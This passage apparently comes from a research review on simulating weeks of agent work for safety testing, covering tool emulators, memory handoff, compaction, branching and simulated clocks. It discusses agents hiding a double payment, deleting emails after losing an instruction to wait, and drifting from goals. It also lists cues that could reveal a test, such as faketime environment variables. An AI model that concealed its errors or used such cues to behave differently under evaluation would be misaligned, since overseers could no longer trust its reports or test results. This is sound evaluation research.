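A judge model flagged facts invented by the simulated tools in 1.33% of conversations, and the rate rose as the researchers removed facts from the starting record. This rate is low for conversations of at most ten turns, but if the invoice agent had one such conversation with its tools on each of its 30 workdays, about a third of runs would contain at least one invented fact ($1 - 0.9867^{30} \approx 0.33$), assuming independent errors. A language model that has to re-read the full record also uses more tokens as the history grows.

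For the invoice test, it would make more sense to divide the work by service. Ordinary code would handle the bank, the ledger and the invoices, since the measurement depends on them and their rules are simple. A language model could emulate the tools that matter less, such as a supplier's help page or a courier's tracking service. The emulator would have read-only access to the coded services, so it could look up a payment but not create one.

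### OpenAI's tool-simulation experiment

The most thorough test of tool simulation uses a different kind of hybrid. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) studied how an unreleased OpenAI model would behave in work that people had already given to an older one. They replayed recorded conversations up to a certain point and let the new model continue. Most of the study concerns ordinary chat and how well the method predicts misbehaviour after release, but one experiment tested agents that use tools.

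The data came from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent. The researchers uniformly sampled about 120,000 trajectories (records of an agent's steps) from those for which they had the complete state of the code. GPT-5.4 had done the original work. GPT-5.5 redid the final turn of each trajectory, which could include many tool calls, and a second copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools' responses.

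The researchers did not connect GPT-5.5 to live systems, because an unreleased model might leak information or damage something during the very test meant to find out whether it would. Nor could they rebuild every outside system as it had been at the time. Instead, they gave the simulator four aids:

- **The original trajectory.** If the new model made the same call as the old one, the simulator could return the recorded result. For a similar call it could adapt that result.
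- **The code as it stood at the time.** The simulator had a copy of the codebase in a container, an isolated environment for running programs. It could run commands that needed no network or other outside state and report what actually happened.
- **A database of past calls and responses.** These came from other conversations and showed what a given tool's output usually looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator could look up what a service would probably have returned, but could not change anything in it.

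The researchers measured realism with a *discriminator*, a model based on GPT-5.4 that had to pick the real version of a conversation's final turn over one with simulated tools. It read the shared beginning of the conversation, then the two versions in random order. It mistook the simulated version for the real one in 11.6% of pairs without the aids and in 49.5% with all four. Each aid appeared to help on its own, and the benefits appeared to add up.

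Parity is 50% because the discriminator must choose one of two versions. If it found no useful difference, it would have to guess, and because the order is random, it would pick the simulated version half the time. A score of 0% would mean that it always recognised the simulation, and a score well above 50% would mean that the simulation looked more real than the real version. Because the score is an average, a discriminator that was reliably right about file edits and reliably wrong about network errors could also score 50%, even though both kinds of pair contained a usable clue.

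The result is impressive for work that depends on so much outside state. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 redo its own final turns, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, which is also some evidence of realistic behaviour. But an agent in a long test might still be able to tell simulated responses from real ones.

The discriminator was only as capable as GPT-5.4, the model that simulated the tools, and may share its blind spots, so a stronger model might notice things the discriminator missed. The researchers also improved the simulator's and the discriminator's prompts against each other over eight rounds, which made the discriminator harder to fool but also fitted the simulator to this particular discriminator.

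The simulator also had unusually good material because it could see the original final turn, the same turn the discriminator compared with the simulator's output, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Williams and colleagues note that the original helps less when the new model takes a very different path. A test of a fictional furniture maker has no original for the simulator to copy.

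Finally, the discriminator judged one turn, while a working agent may see hundreds of replies. On *VibeLifeBench*, the seven models averaged between 203 and 332 tool calls per run. If an agent could tell a simulated reply from a real one 55% of the time, a majority vote over 101 replies would be right about 84% of the time, provided the clues were independent. Clues from a single simulator would overlap, so the true gain would be smaller, but weak clues can still add up to strong evidence over six weeks. The discriminator could only read, whereas an agent can also investigate, for example by requesting the same balance twice or looking for a payment it made two weeks earlier.

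The discriminator had one advantage over an agent because it could compare the two versions side by side. An agent never sees the real alternative, so it might miss differences that the discriminator would catch. The test measured only whether one model could find clues in short stretches of work, not in weeks of it.

### How imitation services change the agent's situation

Mocked services may be too orderly even if no agent could recognise their replies as simulated. The services in *VibeLifeBench* run offline and deterministically, so they fail only when the script or the code makes them. Real services can time out, reject valid passwords or lose their connections for an hour.

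These faults matter when measuring propensities. Williams and colleagues write that "unexpected tool failures often induce misalignment", which is why they wanted the simulator to reproduce the failures in the original records. They give no figures for this effect, so it is an observation from reading many such records, not a measured result. If they are right, testers who use a sandbox whose tools always work will find too little misbehaviour.

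For example, in the invoice test, the agent sends the payment on day 6, the bank carries it out, and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees an error and pays again. Double payments happen this way in real firms, and the error gives the agent an excuse on day 23. A mock bank that always returns a confirmation prevents both this mistake and the excuse. Testers could make the mock fail at a rate taken from real service logs, then compare runs with and without the failure on day 6.

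Emulated tools can have the opposite fault. The invented refusals that Liu and colleagues found would block an agent that had done everything correctly, and nothing it corrected would help. If the agent got around such a refusal by editing the ledger directly, it would be responding to a situation that might never arise in its real job.

Another situation effect arises when actions have no lasting consequences. If a stateless emulator simulates the ledger, the agent may relabel the second payment as a deposit on Monday and find the original label back on Tuesday. A hand-written mock would keep the change, but nothing else would follow from it unless the testers had arranged it. In a real firm, a false deposit would appear in the supplier's next statement and the year-end accounts, and somebody would eventually ask about it. In the sandbox, the agent can conceal the error without having to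 keep up the lie. That could make concealment more common, and it prevents testers from seeing whether the agent would tell further lies to protect the first one. Read-only access keeps real services safe but has a similar problem. An agent that sends a message through such a service and later looks for a reply will find that the message was never sent, unless the simulator keeps track of it.

Test environments also tend to contain too little irrelevant data. A task in *VibeLifeBench* has a median of 36 scripted events over a median of 29 days, or little more than one a day, whereas a real accounts mailbox might receive 36 messages in a morning. Each task does start with plenty of distracting data, added so that agents could not guess the answer from a quick look.

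If the furniture maker's ledger held only 40 entries, the agent would find the overpayment easily, but so would anyone who checked its work. In a ledger of 4,000 entries, the agent might miss the overpayment, or might expect a false deposit to go unnoticed. With a nearly empty mailbox, the agent would also be less likely to lose track of the day-1 instruction to report errors. Using so little mock data could therefore raise or lower the concealment rate.

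A short program can easily generate thousands of old invoices as filler, but every invented invoice needs a matching payment, and together they must produce the right bank balance. Any discrepancy is another error that the agent could report or hide, and the testers would not know to look for it.

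## Carrying state from one session to the next

On day 23 of the invoice test, the agent can learn about the payment it made on day 6 only from persistent state, which is kept in the environment's records, the agent's own files and its memory system.

### Three stores that must survive the night

| Store | In the invoice test | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment's records | The ledger, the mailbox and the bank's list of payments | The services, as a result of what anyone does |
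| Agent's files | Notes for the next morning, a draft cash forecast | The agent, when it thinks something is worth keeping |
| Memory system | Short facts drawn from earlier sessions | The agent, or separate software that reads its work |

The bank's records contain the double payment, but the agent's notes probably don't, because on day 6 the agent thought the payment was ordinary. A memory system might store the payment without the agent deciding to. Hindsight, for example, uses a language model to extract facts after each of the agent's turns, and records the date and the people involved.

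The facts such a system keeps depend on the model that extracts them. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) examined the facts that a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, stored before and after it was trained on a month of simulated work. After training, the share of facts that listed the user as involved fell from 65.3% to 31.5%, and the share that listed the agent rose from 15.7% to 47.0%. In the invoice test, the trained model would be more likely than the untrained one to remember the payment and less likely to remember the manager's instructions.

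Some persistent state is easy to overlook. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works, counts permissions, credentials, open commitments and the triggers that wake an agent later as persistent state. If the invoice agent has scheduled a payment for day 25, a copy of its state that omits the schedule won't reproduce the same agent.

### Stop, save, restore, restart

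SCLATE is a system built at Apple for running agents through simulated weeks, and it handles a session boundary in four steps:

1. **Stop.** The harness can first ask the agent to save the day's key facts. It then writes any unsaved data to disk and shuts the process down.
2. **Save.** The system copies the agent's files, the memory system's data, or both.
3. **Restore.** It loads a saved copy, and refuses one that is incomplete.
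4. **Restart.** It starts the harness and the memory system, waits until both are ready, and delivers the morning's first message.

It matters when the state is saved, because some memory software changes stored memories overnight. In one run, a memory system called GBrain started at 2 a.m. and condensed eight saved facts into three. A snapshot taken on the evening of day 22 would therefore contain different memories from one taken the next morning.

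These steps cover only the agent's side. To restart the invoice test from day 22, testers also need the services' data, the queue of scheduled events and the time on the simulated clock, all copied at the same moment. If they restored the agent's memory from day 22 and the bank from day 21, the agent would remember a payment that was missing from the bank's records. It might conclude that the bank was fake, or spend the day investigating an error that wasn't meant to be part of the test. Testers will probably have to build the tools for this themselves, since Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in handling agent state.

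### What clearing and summarising lose

Clearing the context removes whatever the agent did not store, including its reasons. The ledger shows that the agent paid £4,200 under a new reference number, but not whether it noticed that the invoice resembled an earlier one.

A single session can also outgrow the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can read at once. Most harnesses then have a language model summarise the older material, and the agent continues from the summary. This is called *compaction*. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), the vast majority of popular agents do this, and OpenAI's Codex shows users a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

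The information an agent keeps from one session to the next depends on the handoff method. *RECAP* (2026) has the model write a handoff summary covering progress, decisions, constraints and next steps. The new context contains that summary, the original task prompt, and the agent's last action with its result. The agent therefore always keeps an instruction in the task prompt, but it keeps an instruction the manager emailed on day 1 only if the summary includes it.

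In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) used a harness that carries over only the system prompt and the summary. They gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summarising prompt included an instruction to keep constraints that should persist. Each summary draws on the one before, so a lost rule rarely comes back. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules on average, while those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

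This loss barely showed in the agents' scores, because the agents could reread their progress from disk. The same researchers found that summaries in 44 real coding sessions lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but about 36% of those about how to work or what to leave alone. The furniture maker's rule that the agent must report payment errors the same day is an instruction about how to work.

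An agent that has lost a rule does not necessarily break it. In the programming task, cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules cannot explain why it started. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that losing a rule can cause an agent to break it. They asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, and told it not to act until the user said so. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction and a message telling it to continue, it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary had dropped the instruction to wait in 28 of those 30. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so its loss seems to explain a little over half of these cases. Some of the rest may have happened because summaries recast the task as deleting emails,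 or because the agent took "continue" as permission.

This makes concealment harder to measure. An agent that relabels the second payment while it can still see the day-1 instruction defies the manager in a way that an agent that has lost the instruction does not. Testers should record what the agent could see when it made the choice, and report the two cases separately. They could prevent most of the loss with a tool that Wang and colleagues built, which stores such instructions apart from the summary and kept over 90% of them. But if the furniture maker's own harness has no such tool, the tested agent would be better informed than the one the company uses.

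### Thirty days in one context window

Restarting the agent each morning could well change how often it admits a mistake. If all 30 days run in one long conversation, the agent on day 23 has its day-6 payment, and perhaps its reasoning, in front of it. An agent that restarts has to find the payment in the records, and may learn of its own mistake as if somebody else had made it. Testers might still prefer the single conversation, now that some models can read a million tokens, because it is simpler and nothing needs saving overnight.

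A long context also has problems. *Slipstream* (2026) cites evidence that models become less accurate as the context grows, even when it still contains all the relevant information, and reports that harnesses often compact well before the window is full. A 30-day conversation may therefore become a chain of summaries anyway, with the breaks in different places.

Jung and colleagues adapted LongMemEval, an existing memory test, to run over several sessions. Each question originally came with about 115,000 tokens of past conversation in a single prompt. They spread the conversation over consecutive simulated days, stopped the agent between sessions and asked the question in the last one. With the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash model, the Claude Code harness scored 91 and the Hermes harness scored 51. Hermes's built-in memory had a small size limit and rejected new facts once it was full. Adding Hindsight,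 a memory system with no such limit, raised Hermes's score to 74. The single-prompt version would not have exposed this weakness, because the agent wouldn't have needed its memory.

### When the world changes overnight

The records can also change while the agent is stopped. *ClawMark*, the set of 100 office tasks introduced earlier, is designed around such changes. Each task gives the agent one turn per working day, which begins with a wake-up message and can include many tool calls. The agent works with files, email, a calendar, a knowledge base and a spreadsheet. Some changes between days are "loud events", which the next wake-up message announces. Others are silent, such as new figures in a rate table that nobody tells the agent about.

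Rule-based checks, 1,537 in total, score the 100 tasks without a language model as judge. Each check is a short program that inspects the services after the day's turn and passes or fails the agent. Of these, 55 are "red lines" for things the agent must not do, such as approving a claim too early. In one insurance task, the technical report needed for a decision arrives on day 4, but the model Kimi K2.5 approved the claim on day 3 under pressure from the claimant. It passed seven other checks on the same day's work.

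Of the seven models tested, all now at least a generation old, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest weighted score, 75.8 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.6 passed every check on only 20 of the 100 tasks, but that was more than any other model. On the 73 tasks that lasted exactly three days, six of the seven models scored lower on day 2, when the first outside change arrives, than on day 1. Opus 4.6 fell from 80.6 to 69.0 and Sonnet 4.6 from 83.1 to 72.6, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by less than two points. Qwen 3.6 Plus rose by 1.2 points. Most models recovered slightly on day 3, but six of the seven were still below their day-1 score.

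Agents failed 56.5% of the checks for noticing a silent change and 53.6% of those for entering a result in the right service, compared with 31.6% of all checks. This is consistent with the changes causing much of the drop on day 2, but day 2 also has different checks from day 1, and they may be harder. The drop doesn't show that the agents forgot anything overnight, because the *ClawMark* paper doesn't say whether the harness clears the context between days.

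Like *VibeLifeBench*'s scoring programs, these checks read the records directly. A similar check could detect on day 23 that a payment had become a deposit, but somebody would have to read the transcript to find out whether the agent was hiding an error or had misread the supplier's statement.

### Model, harness and memory as one system

How well an agent carries its work across many days depends on its configuration as well as its model. Jung and colleagues ran ten models through MetaClaw, a benchmark of 346 rounds of work over 30 workdays, on a simulated clock that skipped idle time. They tested each model in ten configurations, each combining one of three harnesses (Claude Code, Hermes or Codex) with no memory, the harness's own memory, or one of three added memory systems. The table shows the percentage of rounds that four of the models passed in six of the configurations.

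| Model | Claude Code, no memory | Claude Code, own memory | Claude Code with Mem0 | Hermes, own memory | Hermes with Mem0 | Codex, own memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2 | 46.0 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 61.9 | 44.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.6 | 60.4 | 66.8 | 64.2 | 64.7 | 48.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 63.9 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 77.8 | 79.5 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 49.7 | 69.7 | 69.4 | 71.4 | 63.3 | 70.8 |

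Opus 4.8 beat Haiku 4.5 by 14 points in Claude Code with the harness's built-in memory, but Haiku scored higher when the Mem0 memory system was added. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next led Opus 4.8 by 22 points in Codex and trailed it slightly in Hermes with Mem0. Every model did better with any memory than with none, but an added memory system did worse than the harness's built-in memory in 11 of 50 comparisons.

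Even the configurations without memory let the agent search transcripts of earlier sessions. These searches made up 7.6% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's tool calls and at most 1.6% of any other model's, which probably explains why Gemini 3.7 Flash did so well without memory.

Each figure comes from a single run, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance, though gaps of 20 points are unlikely to be. The benchmark also measures success at work, not propensities. Still, whether the invoice agent reports its error depends partly on whether it finds the original payment and remembers the instruction to report. A model that searches old transcripts might find both. Saying only that a model conceals errors in 5% of runs would therefore be misleading, because a different harness or memory could change the rate.

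### Branching from a snapshot

When testers replay day 23 many times from the day-22 snapshot, each replay is called a *branch*. The agent and the simulated manager behave a little differently in each branch because language models choose their words partly at random.

Branches from one snapshot share 22 days of history, so they are not independent. Suppose that by day 22 one agent has quoted the wrong balance to the supplier and another has not. All the first agent's branches may then be more likely to end with the agent concealing an error. The correlation between branches of the same history, $\rho$, measures how strongly the shared history affects how they end. It is 0 if the history makes no difference and 1 if all branches of any one history end the same way.

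With $n$ branches per history, the variance of the measured rate is larger than it would be for the same number of independent runs by a factor that statisticians call the *design effect*:

$$D = 1 + (n-1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of branches by $D$ gives the equivalent number of independent runs. For example, suppose there are 5 histories with 100 branches each, and $\rho = 0.3$. Then $D = 1 + 99 \times 0.3 = 30.7$, and the 500 branches are equivalent to $500 / 30.7 \approx 16$ independent runs. Adding more branches to the same 5 histories can never raise this above $5 / 0.3 \approx 17$.

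This makes 100 branches per history a poor use of money. The 5 histories take 110 workdays of agent activity and the branches take another 500. The same 610 workdays would be enough for 26 complete runs to day 23 without any branching. Under these assumptions, the best plan has about 7 branches per history, because a new history takes 22 workdays and a new branch takes only one. That allows 21 histories and 147 branches, with $D = 2.8$, which together give about as much information as 52 independent runs.

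The value of 0.3 is invented. Testers would need a pilot with several histories to estimate $\rho$ for their own scenario, and a handful of histories gives only a rough estimate. If $\rho$ were close to zero, many branches from few histories would be fine.

A high $\rho$ is a particular problem when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the agent always conceals the error after an unusual series of events, but only then, and that series occurs in one history out of 20. A test with five histories would miss the behaviour 77% of the time ($0.95^5 \approx 0.77$), however many branches each history had.

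Published experiments have this structure too. The 100 inbox sessions described above came from 20 random seeds with five versions of the "continue" message. If $\rho$ were also 0.3 for these sessions, they would give about as much information as 45 independent sessions, and the 30% deletion rate would be less certain than it looks.

Branching is more efficient for comparisons, such as the one suggested earlier between a trusting manager and a suspicious one. Both versions start from the same histories, so much of the variation between histories cancels out. Snapshots also save work when the event testers want to study may not happen. If the agent makes the double payment in only one run out of three, testers can check on day 6 and abandon the other two, losing about 12 workdays for each usable history.

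### Invented histories

Testers can save even more by writing the first 22 days by hand or taking them from another model's run. The agent then starts day 23 with a ledger, notes and perhaps a transcript containing choices it never made. If it would not have made the double payment itself, the test puts it in a situation it might never reach in real use. It may also be less inclined to defend a mistake it didn't make, or more inclined to continue as the record suggests.

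*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents continue to drift from a goal when given a history of drift. The agents traded shares in a simulation with instructions to maximise profit, while messages urged them to favour low emissions instead. All the models except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the goal for 30 steps. The researchers then gave the other models a 30-step history in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from the goal. Several continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximising profit. These models all received the same history, so a different one might have produced a different ranking.

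Menon and colleagues also tested models that continued from their own history. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers told it to minimise emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. A model's own history, like an inherited one, can therefore keep it pursuing an old goal. Because the two experiments used different tasks, they don't show whether a model is more committed to its own choices than to inherited ones.

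A model may also recognise that an invented history is not its own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave models transcripts in which the assistant had already misbehaved and asked whether the earlier messages were their own. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of them, but there were no comparable transcripts of its own misbehaviour, so it might have disowned genuine ones too. In a separate test with ordinary conversations, models almost never mentioned a replaced message unless asked. The testing software had also added hidden tags when it reloaded saved messages, and Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a clue. Restoring a genuine snapshot could leave similar traces, so testers should compare the exact text the model receives before and after the restore.

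All of these experiments put the invented past into the agent's context. The invoice agent's context is empty each morning, so it would see an invented past only in ledger entries, old mail and notes. These have less personal style than a transcript and may be harder for the agent to reject as not its own, but none of these experiments tested that. The safest course is to let the agent generate the 22 days of history itself and to arrange only the circumstances that make the mistake likely, such as the new reference number on the reminder.

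## Compressing days into hours with a simulated clock

The harness stops the invoice agent on Friday evening, and nothing happens in the furniture maker's office until Monday morning. In real time, that gap lasts more than 60 hours. In a sandbox it can take a second if all the programs read a clock that the testers control, because the testers can move that clock straight to Monday.

Simulations of other systems often work like this, with time jumping straight from one event to the next. The method is called *discrete-event simulation*. In *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation*, Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2026) apply it to an older kind of software agent that follows plans written by programmers. They argue that testers should simulate the same program they will later deploy, because a simplified stand-in may behave differently.

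Language-model agents complicate the use of a simulated clock because they take time to think. Suppose the agent starts work at 9:00 and needs 12 minutes to match the morning's invoices, and a supplier's correction is due at 9:05. If the clock jumped ahead as soon as the agent began, the correction would arrive before the agent had read anything. If the clock stood still until the agent finished, the correction would arrive after the payments had gone out. In a real office, it would arrive while the agent was working. Testers therefore have to decide how much simulated time the agent's thinking takes, as well as how to skip the nights.

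### Ways to move the clock

The simplest method is to tell the agent what day it is. *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced the 30-workday benchmark that SCLATE later ran. According to Jung and colleagues, the original version simulated the passing of time only through dates written into the prompts. The computer's clock kept real time, so a file the agent created on simulated day 23 would have carried the real date. Xia and colleagues also built a system that retrains the agent's model while the user is away: during set sleeping hours, during meetings in the user's calendar, or after 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity. That system follows real time, so a night simulated only in a prompt doesn't trigger training.

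*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, simulates a smartphone with 12 apps and a clock that keeps running while the model thinks. In one task, the user is due to meet colleagues that day, and the agent must ask them who is ordering the cab, then order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. Jung and colleagues report that the clock runs at real speed unless the agent calls a wait tool, which shortens such waits by speeding up the clock. This saves time only when the agent chooses to wait, and a company's own harness may not have such a tool.

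A clock can also ignore how long the model's computation really takes. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, compare three clocks on 50 games and web tasks, such as winning an auction before it closes. Their Wall Clock runs at real speed while the model thinks. Their Paused Clock stands still. Their Token Clock advances according to how much text the model generates, including its reasoning. If the model generates $n$ tokens before it acts, the simulated delay is

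$$\Delta t = \frac{n}{Bf}$$

where $f$ is the number of screenshots the model receives per simulated second and $B$ is the number of tokens that correspond to one screenshot interval. Tang and colleagues set $f = 1$ and $B = 64$, so 64 tokens take one simulated second. An invoice agent that generated 20,000 tokens in a morning would use up a little over five minutes. The result does not depend on how busy the model provider's servers are. However, carrying out a click or a keystroke takes no simulated time in this benchmark, and an invoice agent might spend much of its day waiting for tools.

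| Method | While the model thinks | While nothing happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in prompts | The simulated date stays the same | The next prompt gives a later date | Programs and files keep the real date |
| Wait tool | The clock runs at real speed | The clock speeds up if the agent calls the tool | The agent has to choose to wait |
| Frozen clock | The clock stands still | Testers need a separate rule | Thinking never makes the agent late |
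| Token clock | The clock advances with each token | Testers need a separate rule | Tools may take no time |
| SCLATE's hybrid clock | The clock runs at real speed | The clock jumps to the next event | Slow servers use up simulated time |

Of these, the hybrid clock is the most suitable for a test that lasts weeks, because it skips idle time without the agent's help and still lets events arrive while the agent is working.

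### SCLATE's loop

SCLATE keeps a list of coming events. Some belong to the test, such as the arrival of an email, and some belong to the agent's side, such as the evening shutdown. In plain terms, the scheduler repeats this loop:

```
while events remain or something is busy:
    if the agent, a tool or a background job is busy:
        let the clock run at real speed
        if an event is due, carry out the earliest one
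    otherwise:
        pick the earliest event on the list
        move the clock to the time of that event
        carry it out
    update the list
```

The last line matters because some events depend on what the agent does. In one Gaia2 scenario, the agent invites four people to a film night, and their replies are due 107, 159, 189 and 200 seconds after it tells the user which day it has chosen. When the agent finished its turn, SCLATE's clock jumped 102 seconds to the first reply. The clock then ran at real speed while the agent booked a cab for the person who had replied, and made two more jumps of 15 and 18 seconds before the end. The scenario covered 334 simulated seconds in 201 real seconds.

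SCLATE waits for a running tool to finish before moving on to the next event, whereas a simpler discrete-event simulation might not. The supplier's 9:05 correction would therefore reach the invoice agent partway through its work. In Jung and colleagues' Gaia2 runs, 36% of the notifications reached Claude Code during a turn. Claude Code queues such messages and shows them to the model at its next step.

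Some harnesses also let an agent set a timer to wake itself later. SCLATE adds these timers to the list, so if an agent asks to be woken at 11 p.m., the clock stops then to give the agent its turn instead of going straight to the morning.

### How programs get the simulated time

Most programs get the time by calling a function in a shared library, a file of common code that the operating system connects to a program when the program starts. libfaketime is a small library with its own versions of these functions. If the operating system loads libfaketime first, the program's calls go there and return the simulated time, so the program itself doesn't have to be changed.

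SCLATE turns on libfaketime with an environment variable, which a program normally passes on to any program it starts, so commands that the agent runs in its shell also get the simulated time. Jung and colleagues found the simulated date in the harness's system prompt, in the output of shell commands and in the timestamps of stored memories. At the start of day 23, for example, Claude Code's opening instructions gave the date as 15 April 2026.

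The method works only for *dynamically linked* programs, which use the shared library's copy of the function. A *statically linked* program contains its own copy, so libfaketime can't replace it and the program gets the real time. All the harnesses and memory systems that Jung and colleagues tested were dynamically linked.

### Testing whether the jumps change the results

Skipping time would be of little use if it changed what agents did, so Jung and colleagues tested whether it does on 50 Gaia2 scenarios. Half came from the Time category, in which the agent has to act at the right moment, and half from the Adaptability category, in which it has to respond to a change. They ran the same agent, Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Hermes harness, seven times per scenario in each of three setups: Gaia2's own software, SCLATE with its clock always at real speed, and SCLATE with time jumps. This gave 1,050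 runs in total.

All scheduled events arrived in the same order on all three systems, half of them within 0.9 seconds of the scheduled time and none more than 2 seconds off. Their pass-rate ranges overlapped. A scenario's outcome differed between a run on SCLATE and a run on Gaia2 about as often as it did between two runs on the same system.

This is good evidence that the scheduler delivers events correctly, but weaker evidence that jumps leave behaviour unchanged. The agent passed few scenarios of these kinds (14% to 15% in a larger test with the same harness), so a difference would have been hard to detect. Jung and colleagues also had to change how Gaia2 was graded for the comparison. Under its original rules, the agent was judged at its first message to the user, so every run of a Time scenario failed, even if the agent went on to finish the task on time. They removed this early stop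 and graded all the runs at the end. Gaia2 scenarios also take place in a single session, with no nights or restarts, and the clock jumped in only about half of the Time runs. Nobody has compared a month of jumps with a real month, and none of these tests measured a propensity.

### How much time the clock saves

MetaClaw's 30 workdays span 40 calendar days, from a Monday to the Friday of the sixth week. The 100 MetaClaw runs that Jung and colleagues used to compare memory systems took a median of 5.9 real hours, 162 times faster than the calendar. For all the runs combined, the speedup was 142 times.

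The speed-up has a simple formula:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{\text{calendar time}}{\text{active time} + \text{overhead}}$$

*Active time* is the time when the agent, a tool or a background job is busy and the clock runs at real speed. *Overhead* is any other real time the test takes, such as time spent jumping the clock forward or copying a snapshot. Idle time appears only in the numerator because skipping it takes almost no real time.

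Jung and colleagues traced one run of Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code in detail. The simulated clock jumped forward 70 times, skipping 39.5 days in 22 real seconds. The run still took 11 hours because the agent was working for nearly all of that time, which limited the speed-up to a factor of about 87.

The speed-up therefore depends mostly on how little the agent has to do. The median of 5.9 hours spread over 30 workdays is about 12 minutes of work a day. An agent that worked eight hours on each workday would be active for 240 of the 960 hours spanned, so the speed-up could not exceed $960 / 240 = 4$, even with no overhead.

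| Active time per workday | Real time for 30 workdays | Maximum speed-up over 40 calendar days |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 6 hours | 160 |
| 1 hour | 30 hours | 32 |
| 4 hours | 5 days | 8 |
| 8 hours | 10 days | 4 |

The overhead of stopping, saving and restarting matters only near the top of the table. At two minutes per workday, it would add an hour to each run, reducing the speed-up from 160 to 137 in the first row and hardly changing it in the last. For an agent with a full day's work, testers would need a faster model or snapshots to save much more time.

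The figure of 162 also shows how little happens in a MetaClaw month. On day 6 of the traced run, the agent started at 10:00 and worked through ten tasks in a row. The clock then jumped 15.6 hours to a memory job at 2 a.m., so the day's work must have ended at about 10:24. Such a run tests whether the agent can carry information through 30 restarts, but it contains far less work than a busy month would. Xia and colleagues also made the tasks harder as the days went on, and in their own tests accuracy was often above 50% in the first ten days and mostly below 30% in the last six. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of time on behaviour. If an agent began to cut corners in week five, the harder tasks could be the reason.

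### Why it saves no tokens

An agent makes no model calls while the harness has it stopped, so skipping a night makes the test shorter but not cheaper. Claude Opus 4.8 used 42 million tokens, including cached text, to complete MetaClaw in Claude Code with the harness's own memory, and would have used about as many over 40 real days. At 42 million tokens per run, the 59 runs needed to detect a 5% concealment rate would use about 2.5 billion tokens.

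The model and its configuration matter much more. For the same 346 rounds on the same kind of clock, GPT-5.4 used 16 million tokens in Codex, while Gemini 3.7 Flash used 625 million in Hermes with an added memory system.

Waiting does use tokens if the agent keeps checking whether anything has happened. Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues tested this at Microsoft in *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, using 100 tasks on imitation websites. A typical task is to watch a music site and like the first new song that mentions a subway. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 one of two waiting tools. The first paused for a fixed number of seconds before the model looked at the page again. The second monitored the page and called the model only when something on it changed.

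With tasks of up to ten minutes, the median cost was $1.17 with the fixed pause and $0.23 with the second tool. With tasks of up to 40 minutes, the costs were $4.65 and $0.48. A hybrid clock wouldn't help much with an agent that uses the fixed pause, because the scheduler counts an agent as busy when it pauses and looks again in the middle of a turn. The clock therefore keeps running at real speed, and every look adds to the cost.

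### Can an agent sense the missing hours?

An agent probably wouldn't detect a jump in the simulated clock directly. A language model runs only when something calls it, so it is idle overnight whether the night is real or skipped. The agent could still infer from the text it reads that something was wrong.

Preliminary experiments with Claude Code and Codex suggest that agents get most of their sense of time from text. Researchers asked the agents how long they had spent on tasks they had just completed. With their full session history and tools, the agents were off by only a few per cent, but their logs were full of timestamps, and many agents searched them for clock readings. When the researchers gave models only a transcript, the estimates were much worse, and removing every mention of time from it roughly doubled the errors. Transcript length alone had a correlation of 0.91 with the real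 duration. After the researchers controlled for length, estimates made within a session still had a correlation of 0.4 with the true time, so the agents may have used something besides the amount of text.

The same agents usually overestimated by a wide margin when predicting how long a task would take. On the tasks they completed successfully, Claude Fable 5 overestimated by a factor of about 3 and GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of about 10. An agent whose estimates are this inaccurate would probably not detect anything unusual in a job that took 12 minutes instead of an afternoon.

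None of these experiments skipped a night, and the tasks took minutes or hours. But if agents learn the time mainly by reading timestamps, testers should worry more about timestamps that contradict one another than about the clock jump itself.

### What can give the clock away

Some published systems already contain possible cues. In the original MetaClaw, the prompt and the computer's clock gave different dates. Jung and colleagues fixed this, but their runs contain other traces. The text that Hermes showed at the start of day 23 included a working directory whose path ended in the number 23, and few real offices name folders this way. The environment variable that turns on libfaketime is another trace. The agent's shell commands receive the simulated time, so the shell must have inherited the variable, and an agent that listed its environment variables would probably see a library with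 "faketime" in its name. The timetable is also unusual for someone with a job. The user sends ten tasks starting at 10:00, each as soon as the agent has finished the last, and then sends nothing until the next morning.

These are documented features of the tests, but Jung and colleagues do not report that any agent noticed them. Several other cues are plausible because of how computers work, although none of the studies of simulated clocks recorded them:

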